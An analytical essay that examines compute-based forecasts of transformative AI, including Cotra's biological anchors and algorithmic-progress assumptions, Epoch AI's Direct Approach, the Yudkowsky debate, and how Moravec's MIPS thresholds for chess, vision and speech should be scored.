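A forecaster can allow for better software by giving a compute requirement a date and a rate of decline. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, did this in her 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute training TAI would take with 2020 algorithms, and assumed that better algorithms would halve this figure every two to three and a half years until it reached a floor. She then worked out when somebody could afford the reduced amount, and her median date was 2052.

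### Six requirements and their floors

Cotra didn't know which biological quantity was the right comparison, so she used six. The blogger Scott Alexander explains how she got them in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Three start from the compute the brain uses to run, which Carlsmith had estimated at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Cotra took 10^15, multiplied it by ten because human designs often do worse than nature's, and assumed a network with about 10^15 parameters. The compute needed to train it depends on the "horizon", which is how long the network acts before it gets feedback on its performance. The other three use the compute of a human childhood, the size of the human genome, and the total compute of every nervous system in evolutionary history.

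| Basis of the estimate | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time (years) | Room for improvement (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 | 100 |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | 3 | 100 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 | 2 | 10,000 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 | 100,000 |

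The last column gives the floor for each requirement. If the requirements fell at their stated rates without slowing, they would reach their floors between 2040 and 2053. After that, only cheaper hardware and bigger budgets could make the remaining compute more affordable. The floors are guesses about what researchers will achieve by 2100, not proven minimums. Cotra allowed a larger total reduction where the starting requirement was higher.

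The medium horizon's requirement of 3 × 10^34 operations would have cost $300 quadrillion in 2020, when a dollar bought about 10^17 operations. Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years, which makes it 256 times cheaper by 2040. By then, better algorithms would also have cut the requirement by their full factor of 1,000. The cost would be about $1.2 trillion, still more than ten times the roughly $100 billion she thought somebody might spend on one model that year. Without better algorithms, it would be $1.2 quadrillion.

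The meaning of "the requirement in 2020" is less obvious for something nobody had built. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Cotra defined it using a hypothetical team of good researchers, about as large as the one behind AlphaGo, that in year Y gets as much money as it likes and two to five years to do the task. The requirement for year Y is the compute the team would buy under the cheapest plan it could come up with. She called the definition convoluted, but said it was the best she could do after about ten hours of thought.

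This differs from the best-known requirement B(t), which covers only programs that exist at date t. The team in Cotra's definition may invent something during the project, so its requirement can't be higher than B(t) and may be much lower. Cotra's requirement also has a value when no existing program could do the task at any scale. However, nobody can measure it, because nobody runs such projects just to find out how much compute they need.

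### Why Cotra chose a slow rate

Cotra's main source for the rate was the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had measured on image classifiers. She also cited their 13-month figure for optimisation software, and Paul Christiano's summary of Grace's survey as consistent with 13 to 36 months. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) quotes her reasons for choosing a slower rate than most of these. Large groups of researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark such as ImageNet, but nobody had trained a transformative model, so the compute needed to train one could fall only as a by-product of other work. Progress might also depend on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control, all getting easier.

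These are sensible reasons, but they don't lead to any particular number. Cotra acknowledged this, writing that there was "massive room for judgment" and that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She also distinguished steady improvement, which was all her sources measured, from breakthroughs that make an impossible project feasible.

### Effective compute and the Direct Approach

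Instead of lowering the requirement each year, a forecaster can keep it fixed and raise the value of each operation. Let C(t) be the physical compute available in year t, R the requirement with the algorithms of a base year, and A(t) the efficiency gain since then. Somebody can do the task when

C(t) ≥ R / A(t), which is the same as C(t) × A(t) ≥ R.

The product C(t) × A(t), called effective compute, is the physical compute that would give the same performance with the base year's algorithms. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* takes a similar definition from researchers at Epoch AI. The two forms of the inequality give the same date, but both treat A(t) as one number. If the gain depends on scale, as the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers suggest, the same training run has a different effective compute for each level of performance.

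Epoch AI's Direct Approach model of 2023 used effective compute and based its requirement on a scaling law for language models rather than on the brain. Epoch AI asked how closely a language model would have to imitate human experts before a judge couldn't reliably tell its scientific writing from theirs within about the length of a paper. The scaling law then gives the compute needed for that quality of imitation with 2023 algorithms. Epoch AI regarded the result as an upper bound, since reasoning might be automated in ways that need less compute, so it moved the whole distribution towards 10^25 FLOP, changing a requirement of 10^32, for instance, to 10^30.

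Three numbers determine the efficiency gain. The baseline is Erdil and Besiroglu's rate for computer vision, expressed as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 0.244 to 0.775. A "domain transfer multiplier" then adjusts the rate for the difference between vision and transformative AI. Its values come from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff, and its median is about 0.66, so they expected slower progress than in vision. The last number is a limit on the total gain. If v is the gain from uninterrupted exponential growth and l is the limit, the model uses

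A = l × (1 − e^(−v/l)).

While v is small compared with l, A is almost equal to v. When v reaches l, A is 63 per cent of v, and it levels off as v grows further. The median limit is about 160,000-fold, larger than any of Cotra's, and the 80 per cent interval runs from about two to twelve orders of magnitude.

The published specification doesn't quite match this description, because the appendix gives the baseline as 0.55 orders of magnitude a year, not 0.4. The spread in the appendix matches an earlier staff poll that the vision estimate was supposed to replace. After the domain multiplier, the median gain over ten years is about 450-fold with the 0.4 baseline and 4,500-fold with the 0.55 baseline. The model's median date for transformative AI was 2029, with a 10 per cent chance that it would come by 2025 and a 10 per cent chance that it would come after 2084.

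### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky agrees that the requirement falls as people learn more, but he objects that nobody knows the function that turns knowledge into a compute requirement. The date of human-level AI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute they need given that knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the available compute. A figure from biology describes how much compute evolution's design uses, and engineers will use a different one.

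He makes the point with electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips clearly use energy in completely different ways. He argues that the same comparison for computation looks more reasonable only because people know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computation, and that this ignorance can't support a forecast.

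Yudkowsky says a term for better algorithms doesn't meet this objection, because the builders of human-level AI will use a different method from the one Cotra imagines, not a slightly more efficient version of it. He proposes testing the forecast's assumption on past systems. If requirements halve every two to three years, researchers should be able to match 2019's GPT-2 with pre-2017 techniques and about twice the compute, and to build a professional-level Go program with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He plainly expects both attempts to fail.

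Yudkowsky is probably right about GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTMs needed far more than twice the compute of a Transformer, even at a tiny scale. But Cotra's definition doesn't restrict the team to old techniques, and a rich team starting in 2017 could have spent its two to five years inventing better ones. Cotra thought such a team could have reached GPT-level performance a couple of years early with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo's level several years early with significantly more. This answers the objection as Yudkowsky worded it, but it replaces an experiment that people could run with one they can't.

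### The replies

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky (2021), then head of Open Philanthropy, considers the comparison between compute and electricity. Suppose AI systems had steadily improved as they used more power, had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and were now approaching the brain's. He would then want a forecast based on watts, if there were no better measure. Compute does have that kind of record, so he thinks it deserves some weight.

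His main reply is that Cotra's figure works as a soft upper bound. By the time somebody can afford to train an enormous network, somebody will have used either that method or a cheaper one. If a new method comes first, the forecast is too late but still useful. Yudkowsky answers that the enormous network might not work at all. He suspected that a brain-sized GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, behaving "like GPT-4 would, but not much better".

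Commenters debated whether better algorithms can substitute for more compute. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, so forecasters should focus mostly on compute. He also thought many software advances happen because more hardware lets people experiment. Vanessa Kosoy replied that a constant number of researchers still produces new algorithms every year. She asked whether alpha-beta pruning, the search method used in old chess programs, could match AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in compute.

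Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that extra compute helps each algorithm only within a certain range, beyond which returns fall steeply. In this model, old and new algorithms do about equally well on small compute budgets, and the main benefit of a new algorithm is a longer range. Christiano's comparisons of old and new chess engines fit this fairly well. Xu also suggested that researchers usually find a suitable algorithm soon after enough compute is available to run it, so overall performance improves smoothly with compute even though the performance of any single algorithm does not.

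Kosoy accepted that this could make a biological figure an upper bound, but not that it justified the estimates based on brain-sized networks. If 2020 algorithms stop improving before they reach human level, the compute needed with them is astronomically large or doesn't exist, and halving it every two years doesn't help. Xu replied that the exchange rate between future compute and 2020 compute might still follow a predictable curve. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, thought that 10^35 FLOP would probably have been enough with 2020 algorithms, and said that Cotra put the chance at 50 per cent. The starting figure is meaningful if they are right about those algorithms, which Yudkowsky doubted.

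### What would count against each side

Cotra's rate is easier to test than her starting figures. The rate is wrong if, across tasks like the ones she cares about, the compute needed for a fixed ability keeps halving much faster or more slowly than every two to three years. A starting figure read as an upper bound is wrong only if somebody uses that much effective compute, with years of competent work, and still doesn't get transformative AI. Success with far less would be compatible with the bound, though it would mean the central date was much too late. The six medians run from 10^28 to 10^41, so a failure at one of them wouldn't rule out the higher ones.

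Yudkowsky's general claim would be hard to maintain if old methods matched modern results with roughly the extra compute that Cotra's rate implies, or if large networks trained by the methods of 2020 reached human level at around the predicted compute and date. The claim is otherwise hard to refute. He wrote that if human-level AI came in 2025 by a known route, Cotra's model would have been wrong, and that if it came in 2040, it would come by an unknown route. He also warned that Cotra's ranges are so wide that a correct forecast could be a coincidence.

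His guess about GPT was much easier to prove wrong, and it has held up poorly. Language models have improved far beyond GPT-4. Some of the improvement comes from training models to reason at length, so the newer models aren't an exact test of a scaled-up GPT-3, but they are still large networks trained by gradient descent. He was also wrong in 2021 to doubt that mixture-of-experts would prove useful, since it became a common design. Its success helps his argument a little, because he had used the technique as an example of a modest change that could disrupt a steady halving rate.

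Alexander concluded in February 2026 that the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind had not happened, and that Cotra had mostly been right to bet on smooth, measurable progress. There is good evidence that the performance of the best models has improved smoothly. The evidence is weaker for efficiency alone, because Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most of the efficiency gain comes from a single change, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

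### Cotra's rate against later measurements

Alexander had suggested in a 2022 review that the rate hardly mattered. He replaced Cotra's rate with a halving time of 18 months, changed several other inputs, and found that the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But most of the other changes, such as lower spending and a slower fall in hardware prices, pushed the date back while the faster halving brought it forward, so his result couldn't show how much the halving rate mattered by itself.

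In 2026 Alexander named Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress as the main error. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had compared Cotra's inputs, and those of Tom Davidson's 2023 successor model, with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the data showed about 200 per cent, a tripling. Over five years the two rates compound to factors of 3.7 and 243. According to Alexander, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, against a forecast of 3.6-fold. If those figures are right, faster algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, its forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

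Alexander attributes the gap between 30 and 200 per cent a year to Cotra's source, Hernandez and Brown, arguing that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target and that requirements fall faster for hard ones. But Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months is equivalent to 68 per cent a year, so Cotra's decision to use a slower rate accounts for about a third of the gap. Hernandez and Brown also found almost the same halving time for a considerably harder ImageNet target, so the rest of the gap may have more to do with the difference between images and text than with difficulty.

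The factor of 3 is uncertain. Barnett (2025) also gives it as the current rate, but cites Ho and colleagues' study of language models, so this isn't a separate confirmation. Later estimates run from a factor of 1.57 a year for small models to about 60 for matching old scores. Even the lowest is faster than Cotra's 1.3. But all of these estimates are for language models on existing tests. Cotra was forecasting the rate for a transformative model, which nobody has measured, and she chose a slower rate because she expected such a model to be different.

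Marius Hobbhahn, another commentator whom Alexander quotes, objected that Cotra had used a single fixed halving time where she needed a distribution that could change. Epoch AI's model draws its rate at random for each simulated future, but the rate then stays the same until the limit begins to constrain it. Cotra's floors have the same weakness as her fixed halving time. At a factor of 3 a year, a requirement falls a hundredfold in a little over four years and a thousandfold in just over six. If the language-model rate applies to Cotra's requirements, then by about the end of 2026 four of the six had reached the floors she set for 2100.

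## How the score changes with the scoring rule

Moravec attached no rate of decline to his figures, so anyone who scores them has to choose a date and a kind of requirement to compare them with. The effect of that choice is clearest for chess, because it has better measurements than any other task on his list.

### Chess under four definitions

Moravec calculated his 3 million MIPS from Deep Blue itself after the match, so the figure should equal the first-achievement requirement by construction, but even this depends on how one counts. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999), written by the chips' designer, estimates that each position would take up to 40,000 instructions on an ordinary computer, where Moravec used 16,000. At the sustained speed of 200 million positions a second, 40,000 instructions per position gives 8 million MIPS, or 1/12 of the brain estimate instead of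 1/30. With every chip busy, the machine could have examined about a billion positions a second, which gives 40 million MIPS.

Nobody measured the fixed-program requirement, which is the compute that Deep Blue's own program needed to play at Kasparov's level. Hsu thought that more software work could have made the system two to four times as fast, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge instead. Less hardware could probably have produced the same strength.

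One useful date for the best-known requirement is 2006, when Rybka 1.2 led the Swedish rating list at 2902. Kasparov was then rated 2851, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the highest human rating ever as 2882. The Swedish testers ran Rybka on a 1.2 GHz Athlon processor, which reaches about 3,600 MIPS on the Dhrystone benchmark, a standard speed test. A later date gives a much lower figure, since Stockfish 8, from 2016, needed 68 MIPS in Hippke's first test.

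| Requirement | Compute (MIPS) | Moravec's 3 million is |
|---|---|---|
| First achievement, Deep Blue | 3 to 8 million | right, or up to 2.7 times too low |
| Fixed program, Deep Blue's own | not measured, probably lower | probably somewhat too high |
| Best known in 2006, Rybka 1.2 | at most 3,600 | at least 830 times too high |
| Best known in 2016, Stockfish 8 | at most 68 | at least 44,000 times too high |
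| Least possible | at most 68 | at least 44,000 times too high |

### Whether chess still supports the brain estimate

Moravec argued that Deep Blue had 1/30 of the brain's computing power and that Kasparov could plausibly apply 1/30 of his brain to chess. Replacing Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS with 68 MIPS lowers the fraction to 1 in 1.5 million, and 68 MIPS is slightly less than a housefly's mental power on Moravec's scale.

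Keeping the 1/30 ratio would now put the whole brain at about 2,000 MIPS, only twice Moravec's figure for the retina. It is far more sensible to drop the ratio and accept that Kasparov's brain is very inefficient at chess. Moravec already accepted a more extreme inefficiency for arithmetic, where he rated people at under a millionth of a MIPS. Nobody takes that as evidence that the brain is a weak computer, so the low requirement for chess doesn't refute his brain estimate. But if ratios of 1/30 and one in 1.5 million are both acceptable, chess can't support the estimate either.

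The fraction also has to vary from person to person. Moravec conceded in *Robot* (1998) that "hardly anyone else" could match Kasparov's efficiency. In Hippke's second test, Stockfish 8 needed about 83,000 positions per move to play at a rating of 2850, but only 4,300 to play at 1900. A club player's brain is much like Kasparov's, so the same argument would need a fraction about twenty times smaller for a club player.

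A better defence of Moravec is that his brain estimate comes from 1990s vision programs and his chess figure from a 1990s chess machine. Replacing only the chess program with a modern one compares software from two different dates. If edge-detection programs had improved as much as chess programs, the chess figure would still be 1/30 of the brain estimate.

At one instruction per image point, the retina's job takes at least 10 MIPS, so Moravec's figure of 1,000 MIPS can fall by a factor of 100 at most. That would lower the brain estimate to a million MIPS, and Stockfish's 68 MIPS is 1/15,000 of that. Chess therefore doesn't support the brain estimate even when the chess and retina figures both assume the best software, so the estimate has to rest on the retina alone.

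### Counting both programs the same way

The factor of 44,000 is the ratio of two figures obtained in different ways. Moravec multiplied positions by instructions per position, while Hippke took the 68 MIPS from a list of processor speeds. The figures are also based on different amounts of time per move.

The position counts in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* allow a consistent comparison. If each position takes 16,000 instructions, as Moravec estimated, 83,000 positions take 1.3 billion. The rating list Hippke used as a baseline allows 22.5 seconds a move, so Stockfish 8 needs 59 MIPS, close to the original 68. Deep Blue had three minutes a move, and at that pace Stockfish 8 needs only 7 MIPS, which widens the gap between the two machines to a factor of about 430,000.

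Stockfish uses roughly 16,000 instructions per position. Hippke lists a 75 MHz Pentium at 6,200 positions a second and a 500 MHz Pentium III at 127,000. Those processors run at about 140 and 1,700 MIPS on Dhrystone, which gives 23,000 and 13,000 instructions per position. Counting both programs consistently therefore makes Moravec's figure look worse.

A 2009 tournament confirms the rough size of the gap without simulated hardware. Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, played ten games against people in Buenos Aires. It won nine and drew one, earning a performance rating of 2898. It searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, 10,000 times fewer than Deep Blue, which is about 320 MIPS by Moravec's conversion. Ten games against weaker opponents can't establish a rating precisely, but they leave little doubt that 3 million MIPS was far more than the task required by then.

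### How falling requirements move the date

A forecaster who wants a date needs the speed of the available computers as well as the requirement. Suppose computers start at H MIPS and double in speed h times a year. The task starts at C MIPS, and better software halves this s times a year. After t years the computer has H × 2^(ht) MIPS and the task needs C × 2^(−st). The two are equal when

2^((h + s)t) = C / H,

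t = log₂(C / H) / (h + s).

Moravec estimated that the machines available to individual AI programs in 1998 ran at 500 MIPS and that their speed doubled every year. With C at 3 million MIPS and H at 500, C / H is 6,000, and its base-2 logarithm is 12.6. If software never improves, ordinary machines reach Kasparov's level after 12.6 years, in 2010. If software improvements halve the compute requirement every two years (s = 0.5), they reach it after 8.4 years, in 2006.

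The actual date was about 2006, judging by the rating list and by results against people. Kasparov drew matches with two programs in 2003, and the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz at the end of 2006. The Swedish association had calibrated its ratings in 2000 with games against human players, so its 2902 rating is more comparable with Kasparov's 2851 than most computer ratings are. The ratings could still have drifted over the next six years.

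Eight yearly doublings take 500 MIPS to 128,000 MIPS by 2006. For that to be enough, software would have had to cut the requirement of 3 million MIPS about 23-fold in those eight years, halving it about every 21 months.

This result is very sensitive to h, because any growth that hardware didn't supply goes down as software progress.

| Hardware doublings a year (h) | Speed in 2006 (MIPS) | Implied software gain by 2006 | Date with no software gain |
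|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128,000 | 23 | 2010 |
| 0.75 | 32,000 | 94 | 2014 |
| 0.5 | 8,000 | 375 | 2023 |

The assumption that computer speed would double every year was too optimistic. At that rate, computers would have gone from 500 MIPS to the brain estimate of 100 million MIPS by about 2015, but Moravec expected computers that fast in the 2020s. One of the fastest desktop processors of 2006 ran at about 27,000 MIPS, close to the middle row, so a gain of around 100 is a better estimate than 23.

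Even that is too low, because Rybka earned its 2902 on the 3,600-MIPS Athlon, not on the fastest processor of 2006. That makes the gap at least 830. The formula gives the date when the falling requirement meets the rising speed, but 2006 was only when a program of that strength topped this list. The processor had been on sale for more than five years by then, so chess players had been waiting for the program. The Swedish testers ran the top programs on the same type of Athlon from 2001 to 2007, and the best rating rose from 2709 to 2935 entirely because the programs improved.

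### Why one success can't identify the error

A gap of 830 can arise in two ways. Moravec's threshold may have been 830 times too high for the software of 1997, or it may have been right in 1997 and software may have cut it 830-fold by 2006. Any mixture fits equally well. If k is the factor by which he overestimated the original requirement and g is the later software gain, the success in 2006 shows only that

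k × g ≥ 830.

Two forecasters could therefore predict nearly the same date from very different assumptions about the starting compute requirement and software progress. With h at 0.75, one who started from 27,000 MIPS and expected no software progress would have predicted late 2005. One who started from 3 million MIPS and expected software to halve the requirement every 15 months would have predicted 2006. An evaluator couldn't tell from the outcome which of them understood chess programs better.

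Separating k from g requires measuring the best software of 1997 at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue doesn't provide that measurement, because IBM built it around special chips that did most of the search with less sophisticated methods than ordinary processors could have used. Hsu's team searched the first eight half-moves in software, with elaborate rules for looking further along forcing lines, and left the rest to the chips. They had some evidence that applying those rules throughout the search would have made the machine significantly stronger, but they thought trying to build the rules into the chips in time was too risky.

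The rating list gives a rough estimate instead. HIARCS 6.0, its leader in 1997, was rated 2418 on a 200 MHz Pentium of roughly 380 MIPS, which was 432 points short of 2850. If each doubling of speed added 70 points, HIARCS would have needed about 27,000 MIPS to reach 2850. At 50 points a doubling, it would have needed about 150,000 MIPS.

On those figures, Moravec's 3 million was 20 to 110 times too high for the software of 1997, and better software then cut the requirement 8- to 40-fold by 2006. Both sources of error matter, but the original overestimate may well be larger than the effect of later software progress. These ranges depend on the assumption that HIARCS would have kept gaining at a steady rate over six to nine doublings.

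Someone could replace the assumption with an experiment by running a 1997 program on later machines to find the speed at which it reaches a rating of 2850. Christiano proposed a similar match in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers*. After Rebel 6 lost every game in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke slowed Stockfish 13 until the two engines were roughly equal. Rebel then examined 16 million positions per move, 800 times as many as Stockfish's 20,000.

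Such a match measures g without relying on Deep Blue, though over a longer period than 1997 to 2006. Finding k also requires Rebel's rating at that speed in a pool that includes people. If that rating were near 2850, the requirement with 1990s software would be about 1,400 MIPS at three minutes a move, and nearly all of Moravec's error would come from the original figure.

### Training gains and running thresholds

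To adjust one of Moravec's figures for better software, an evaluator has to use a gain in the compute needed to run a program. The best-known measurement for neural networks, the 44-fold gain over AlexNet, is of training compute. An evaluator can use it to adjust a forecast of training compute, such as Cotra's, but not an estimate of how fast a robot's computer must be.

Using the wrong gain can move a threshold in the wrong direction. If a vision program that Moravec rated at 10,000 MIPS had changed as image classifiers did between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, dividing by the 4.3-fold training gain would lower the threshold to 2,300 MIPS. But the program would need 26,000 MIPS, because GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as many operations per photograph as AlexNet. If the program only had to match AlexNet's accuracy, the right gain to use would be the 18-fold gain in running compute.

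For chess the problem is milder, because Stockfish 8 has no neural network to train. But the 68 MIPS figure still excludes the computers that played thousands of fast test games during Stockfish's development. A programmer limited to machines of the early 1990s might never have developed the same program.

Moravec's remark about factory computers 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own is, taken literally, a second forecast that nobody seems to score. It sets a limit on training hardware but not on total training compute, because he didn't say how long the training run would last.

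### A vision task, a speech task and language

Moravec based his figure of 10,000 MIPS for finding three-dimensional objects in clutter on demonstrations that took about 36 billion instructions. The ShuffleNet behind the 18-fold gain needs about 43 million floating-point operations to classify a photograph as accurately as AlexNet, roughly 800 times fewer. This isn't a fair score for his figure, because the network names the main object in a picture, while his programs had to locate objects in space so that a robot could pick them up. The units of compute also differ. At most, the comparison suggests that the visual recognition part of the job came to need much less compute than he thought.

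Over the same years, the standard rose. EfficientNet-L2, one of the most accurate classifiers of its time, used about 540 billion operations per photograph, over 700 times as many as AlexNet and 15 times Moravec's figure of 36 billion. His figure is therefore too low compared with the best network available, though far too high compared with the network that met the 2012 standard with the fewest operations.

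For speech, Moravec's 115 MIPS is the speed of the hardware that ran Sphinx II in 1992. In 2006 a Carnegie Mellon team adapted Sphinx II for hand-held devices as PocketSphinx. On a 206 MHz device, PocketSphinx took 0.87 seconds to process a second of speech, about eight times faster than before the team's changes. A StrongARM processor, the usual kind in such devices, runs at about 240 MIPS at that clock speed. Real-time recognition therefore required about 210 MIPS after the changes and about 1,700 before them, for a vocabulary of only about a thousand words.

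Speech recognition hadn't become harder since 1992. The original machine had special signal-processing circuitry, while the hand-held processor lacked even built-in floating-point arithmetic. Moravec's figure can therefore look too low by a factor of 2 or 15 for essentially the same program. The eightfold improvement is real, but an evaluator who compared the 1992 and 2006 figures would miss it.

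Newer speech programs do much more and use more compute. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, handles unrestricted vocabulary in dozens of languages. A rough count from the dimensions of its smallest version gives one to two billion operations per second of speech, about ten times Moravec's figure. Whisper was also trained on 680,000 hours of recordings, compared with hundreds for Sphinx II. Neither PocketSphinx nor Whisper shows how little compute Sphinx II's original job would need today, because neither was designed to minimize compute for that job.

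Language is even harder to score, because Moravec gave no MIPS figure for it. He mentioned that machines had begun to translate, but the only figure available for comparison is his estimate of 100 million MIPS for everything a brain does. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, uses about 350 billion operations to produce a token. At ten tokens a second, it uses 3.5 trillion operations a second, about 1/30 of the brain estimate. This matches his fraction for chess only by coincidence, and GPT-3 didn't write as well as a good human writer. Since then, the cost of running a model that reaches a given exam score has probably fallen about threefold a year, judging by prices, while the best models use far more tokens on each answer. Without a stated standard, one could place the compute requirement almost anywhere between what a given exam score now requires and what the best models use.

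### First achievement, the best program now, or no single number

Scoring against the first achievement suits people who need to plan, because they want to know when a machine will first do the task and how large that machine will be. The answer also doesn't change afterwards. The rule avoids marking a forecaster down in 2016 for failing to foresee programs that nobody had written in 1998, which seems unfair. By this rule, Moravec's chess figure is wrong by a factor of three at most, but he deserves little credit for that because he had already seen the match.

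The drawback of scoring by first achievement is that the result depends on the sponsor's budget. Hsu noted that IBM's supercomputer line included a machine with over 4,000 processors, enough for a chess computer more than a hundred times faster than Deep Blue without any new chips. If IBM had paid for it, the first-achievement requirement would have been over 300 million MIPS, three times Moravec's figure for a whole brain, even though the chess would have been no harder.

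If a forecaster wrote that a task needs a certain amount of compute, the right comparison is the best program available now, because a program that needs less compute refutes the claim no matter when the program was written. The best program also matters to anyone who hopes to prevent a use of AI by restricting fast computers, because people who want to get around the restriction will run it.

However, the rule favours low guesses when it is used to rank forecasters. Suppose that three people in 1997 had named 3 million, 30,000 and 100 MIPS for champion-level chess. If they were scored against Stockfish 8, the person who named 100 MIPS would win easily, although no chess program of 1997 could have played at that level on 100 MIPS. The rule also makes almost every estimate based on existing programs look worse the longer the evaluator waits.

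One argument against scoring single-number forecasts is that the figures for champion-level chess range from 7 MIPS to 8 million MIPS, though none of them comes from a bad measurement. They differ in the program, the date, the pace of play and the counting method. A forecast of "3 million MIPS" alone specifies none of these, so a precise error factor depends more on the evaluator's choices than on the forecast. Another argument is that people will remember the factor and forget the choices.

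Refusing to score any compute-threshold forecast would be too lenient, because many forecasters predict more than the compute required. Moravec expected robots able to do almost any simple chore by perhaps 2010, running at first on 5,000 MIPS and then on 10,000. Desktop processors had passed 10,000 MIPS by 2006, but no such robot existed in 2010. The forecast was therefore wrong about the date, and no later program can change that. Its failure doesn't settle whether 10,000 MIPS would be enough with the right program.

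The fairest rule is to score each forecast as the forecaster worded it. Moravec's list mostly describes what a given speed "can" do, and his figures of 3 million MIPS for chess and 115 MIPS for speech are correct in that sense, because those speeds are enough. But his chart presents the figures as the smallest computer needed, and by that standard the chess figure is too high by a factor of at least 44,000.

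### What a scorable forecast has to state

The chess case gives an idea of how much each missing detail is worth.

| Detail | Choices for chess | Change in the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of play | 2800 or 2900 | 1.5-fold |
| Instructions per position | 16,000 or 40,000 | 2.5-fold |
| Time for a move | 22.5 seconds or three minutes | 8-fold |
| Date of the program | 2006 or 2016, at three minutes a move | about 500-fold |

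The standard has little effect here because Stockfish 8 gains rating points quickly at such low speeds. It matters much more where further progress takes a lot more computing power. Thompson and colleagues found that steady improvement took exponentially more computing power in every field they studied, so a small change in the target can greatly change the amount required.

A rating alone doesn't describe the standard, either, because results also depend on how much time the players have. According to Hsu, a computer first beat a grandmaster in a five-minute game in 1977 and at the normal pace 11 years later, so a forecast of "beating grandmasters" could have come true on either date, depending on the time limit. In 1998 the program Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, by 4½–1½ in fast games and lost to him 1½–½ in slow ones.

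A forecaster also has to specify the kind of machine, its memory, and any limit on training or other preparation, and say whether the compute is meant to be necessary or only sufficient. A version of the chess forecast that meets these conditions might read: by the end of 2006, a program will play at 2850 or better, in a pool calibrated against people, at three minutes a move, on one desktop processor of at most 128,000 Dhrystone MIPS with 256 megabytes of memory. It would set no limit on preparation. Rybka fulfilled that forecast on a processor about 36 times slower than the limit.

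A single limit still doesn't show how much margin the forecaster expected. A better forecast would give probabilities for several limits at the same date, such as 10 per cent for 1,000 MIPS, 50 per cent for 30,000 and 90 per cent for a million. An evaluator could then check over many tasks whether the events given 50 per cent happened about half the time. The limits for 2016 at the same probabilities would be lower, and the difference between the two sets would show how fast the forecaster expected software to improve.
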